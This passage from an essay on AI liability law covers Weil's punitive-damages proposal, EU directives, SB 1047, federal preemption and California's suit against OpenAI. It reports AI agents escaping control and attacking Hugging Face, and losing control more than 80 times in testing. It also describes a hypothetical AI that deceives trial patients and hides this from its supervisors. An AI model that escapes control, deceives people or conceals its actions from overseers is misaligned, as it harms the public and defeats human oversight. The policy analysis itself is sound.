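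*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds that a person who loses a job or a loan to an arbitrary system usually has no remedy unless the loss amounts to discrimination. It describes how German journalists tested hiring software that scored people's personalities from videos. Such tests expose bad systems but give rejected applicants no power over the company.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect, as long as the law requires companies to keep the necessary records and share them. A manager's motives are hard to examine, but a court can order a company to hand over its model and run it again with different applicants.

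### Harm that nobody could pay for

Causation was unusually clear in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI admitted that its agents carried it out. It would be much less clear if one company built an agent on another's model, a customer gave the agent vague instructions, and a criminal planted a misleading message on a website the agent read. Each could blame the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether existing liability law is adequate, since harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and agents increasingly act without much oversight.

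Even a victim with perfect evidence can't collect money the defendant doesn't have. Suppose a company worth $500 billion releases a system with a 1 in 500 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $1 billion. If the possible damage is $10 trillion, the expected harm rises to $20 billion and the company's expected loss is still $1 billion. A large enough catastrophe might also shut down the courts where victims would sue.

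Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making companies pay for such risks when something smaller goes wrong. Courts would do this through *punitive damages*, which they add to a victim's compensation. In his example, an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial deceives them and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug then injures 100 people, causing each $100,000 of harm.

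| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 100 × $100,000 | $10 million |
| Risk of an uninsurable catastrophe | 0.2% of $1 trillion | $2 billion |
| Punitive damages per patient | $2 billion ÷ 100 | $20 million |

Weil would make a company pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as the injuries it caused. The proposal also includes strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a system's dangerous abilities. A company that couldn't persuade an insurer or its investors to cover the risk couldn't deploy the system.

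American law would have to change a good deal. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. He thinks state courts have the power to drop the malice or recklessness requirement, but that legislatures are more likely to do it.

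### Objections from the same side

Much of the criticism comes from other people who worry about catastrophe. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung (lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation*) saw liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI directly. They worried that it adapts slowly and that reckless developers might ignore it. Weil replied that legislators can announce the rules in advance and that insurers would restrain reckless developers.

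A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. If it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and few experts can tell those probabilities apart. Weil replies that regulators need the same estimate to decide how strict a rule should be, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a good reply to people who favor regulation, but a weaker answer to a company that has to pay an extra $1.8 billion because one jury believed a different expert.

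A more serious problem is that Weil's method depends on *warning shots*, accidents small enough for a company to pay for. Suppose a dangerous system has only a one in ten chance of causing such an accident. The company can then expect to pay a tenth of $2 billion, or $200 million, for a $2 billion risk. Multiplying the damages by ten would correct this, but a large enough award would bankrupt the company too. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if companies don't expect warning shots.

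Liability might even make small, embarrassing accidents rarer without making anyone safer, because a company could train its agents to avoid them while leaving the more dangerous flaw in place. Weil calls this a real danger in a reply to a reader of his forum post *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would base punitive damages largely on whether the measures that prevent the small harm would also reduce the large one.

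Others would limit what developers owe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favors making developers alone strictly liable, up to a cap, for a narrow group of catastrophic accidents. American law treats nuclear power somewhat similarly. Weil objects that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so a cap would leave the public with the worst part of the risk. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers making it a crime, without proof of intent, to let an agent escape. It compares this to how Britain treats chemical leaks, but notes that developers are already trying to prevent escapes and have not succeeded.

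The punitive damages Weil proposes would do little for Workday's applicants, because an unfair rejection isn't evidence that a trillion-dollar disaster nearly happened. But court-ordered access to a company's records would help both rejected applicants and hacked companies. Writers on either side seldom make this connection. One modest sign of contact is that the website of a Harvard center best known for internet law has an announcement of a talk by Weil, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. The announcement dates the talk to February 27 and lists an AI law association at the law school as a co-sponsor (Harvard College, 2026).

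### Europe drops one directive and keeps another

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 came close to a law for both cases. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* describes how a court could have ordered a company to disclose documents and logs to someone with a plausible claim. If the claimant then proved that the company had broken a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output, unless the company showed otherwise. The proposal covered discrimination as well as injury and property damage.

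Groups with quite different concerns wanted the EU's AI liability plans to be stronger. The European consumer organization BEUC wanted companies to bear the burden of proof, and the Future of Life Institute wanted strict liability for general-purpose AI. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in 2024 that the plans neglected economic and immaterial harm. These positions were compatible, but each group argued for its own.

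In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach" that would benefit large technology companies. In April the Center for Democracy & Technology's European office and other civil society organizations wrote to the Commission to protest and ask for new rules. The most visible protest came from Parliament and consumer and digital rights groups, not from university centers on either side.

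The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and victims don't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume that a product is defective if a company refuses. They can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

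This is a large improvement for people injured by a faulty medical AI, but it wouldn't help in either of the two cases above. Only individuals can claim, so a hacked company can't. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to private property or data, but not for discrimination or purely financial losses by themselves. Rejected applicants therefore have to rely on each country's discrimination laws, without the help with evidence that the withdrawn directive would have given them.

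### Who wanted SB 1047?

The two sides came closer to working together on California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms," such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. This would have turned negligence law's general duty of care into a specific duty for frontier developers. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who failed to meet it, but victims would have gained no new right to sue.

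California's SB 1047 is the best example here of people from both sides working on the same text, though none of its three sponsors was a university center. In California, outside groups often sponsor a bill, which means they help draft it and find support for it. One sponsor of SB 1047 was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Another, Economic Security California Action, works on economic inequality and corporate power. The third, the youth organization Encode Justice, has its roots in present harms. It began in 2020 as a campaign against a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores.

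University researchers mostly took part as individuals. Stuart Russell, who founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, supported the bill in a joint letter with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it because she thought it would harm open models and academic research. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women later urged the governor to sign it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic said after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

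The centers that study discrimination, labor and surveillance were much less visible, understandably, since the bill would not have addressed biased hiring tools. A separate California bill that year, AB 2930, would have required employers to assess automated tools for discrimination, but it died at the end of August without a final vote. Legislators considered the two bills at the same time, but no campaign presented them as parts of one program.

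Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings or for critical decisions. Ethics researchers often make the same argument, and the veto helped companies that opposed the bill for other reasons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn about people who cite the other community's concerns as cover without changing their own priorities. It would be unfair to assume that Newsom was doing this, because his veto message also said that small, specialized models could be just as dangerous. But he could use one side's argument against the other side's bill partly because the two had not agreed on a common position. California's later frontier law, SB 53, kept the focus on catastrophe but relied mainly on disclosure.

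### A shared opponent in Congress

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws specifically about AI. The bill included civil liability among the requirements that states could not impose only on AI. States could not have enforced a law against biased hiring software or the kind of strict liability that Weil wants, so both sides had a lot to lose.

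The advocacy group Demand Progress organized a letter against the ban, and Georgetown's Center on Privacy & Technology was one of about 140 organizations that signed it. Most of the others were not university centers, and they included unions, civil rights groups and associations of technology workers. The signers warned that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm without answering to lawmakers or the public. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and the Future of Life Institute also campaigned against the ban. No catastrophic-risk center at a university seems to have taken such a prominent part, perhaps partly because several are in Britain.

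Forty attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators from both parties also objected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Given that margin, Republican governors and senators who wanted to protect their states' powers probably mattered more than researchers did.

This was the widest alliance of the period and the one that required the least agreement, because opponents of the ban didn't have to agree on what states should do with the powers they kept. A union that wanted limits on workplace monitoring could sign the same letter as a group that feared extinction. They would have had to decide whose harm to cover if they had written a liability law together.

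Late in 2025, Republican leaders tried and failed to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put some states at risk of losing federal broadband money. It can't repeal state laws, but it can make them more expensive to defend.

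Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut employers can't use AI as a defense against a discrimination claim, which Mills calls the strictest state rule on employer liability. The 2025 ban would probably have blocked this rule because the rule is specific to AI. In June 2026, a federal judge refused to remove claims under California law from the Workday case because Workday has its headquarters in California (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). Those claims rest on general discrimination law, which the ban would mostly have left alone.

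### California sues OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. It appears to be the first suit by a US state over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which cites the BBC. Bonta relies on existing law rather than a new AI law. He accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, for misleading people about its safeguards, and of creating a *public nuisance*, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as safety.

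States have used nuisance law against the makers of lead paint and opioids, with mixed results. California courts made paint companies pay to remove lead from homes, but Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021. Nuisance law suits this case better than the usual kinds of liability because the state doesn't have to add up Hugging Face's losses and can ask a judge to stop a danger before it harms anyone else.

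The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed signs over several weeks that the models had escaped. The state also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state can prove these claims, a private victim might win a negligence case too. That would make Weil's worry about proving carelessness less pressing, at least for incidents as well documented as this one.

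The state, like rejected job applicants, has had trouble getting information from a company. It complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An attorney general can go back to a judge for more, but most applicants can't afford to.

In Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit singles the company out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also points to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports the company has published. A problem shared by every laboratory may be a reason to sue more of them. It could also help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry, though courts don't have to accept normal precautions as reasonable.

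Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a similar remedy for harm by AI agents under the doctrine of unjust enrichment, in which a company returns what it gained at other people's expense. The penalties are hard to predict because California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and the total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if the judge counted 80 losses of control, but $2.5 billion if the judge counted a misleading promise to each of a million users. Neither figure depends on how close the agents came to a catastrophe, as Weil's damages would.

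The complaint draws on arguments from both sides. It blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety, as critics of corporate power have long done, and it quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the danger of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control." State lawyers combined these arguments using laws much older than the divide. Boone reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to children and adults who used its chatbot, so courts may soon hear evidence about both present harms and loss of control involving the same company.
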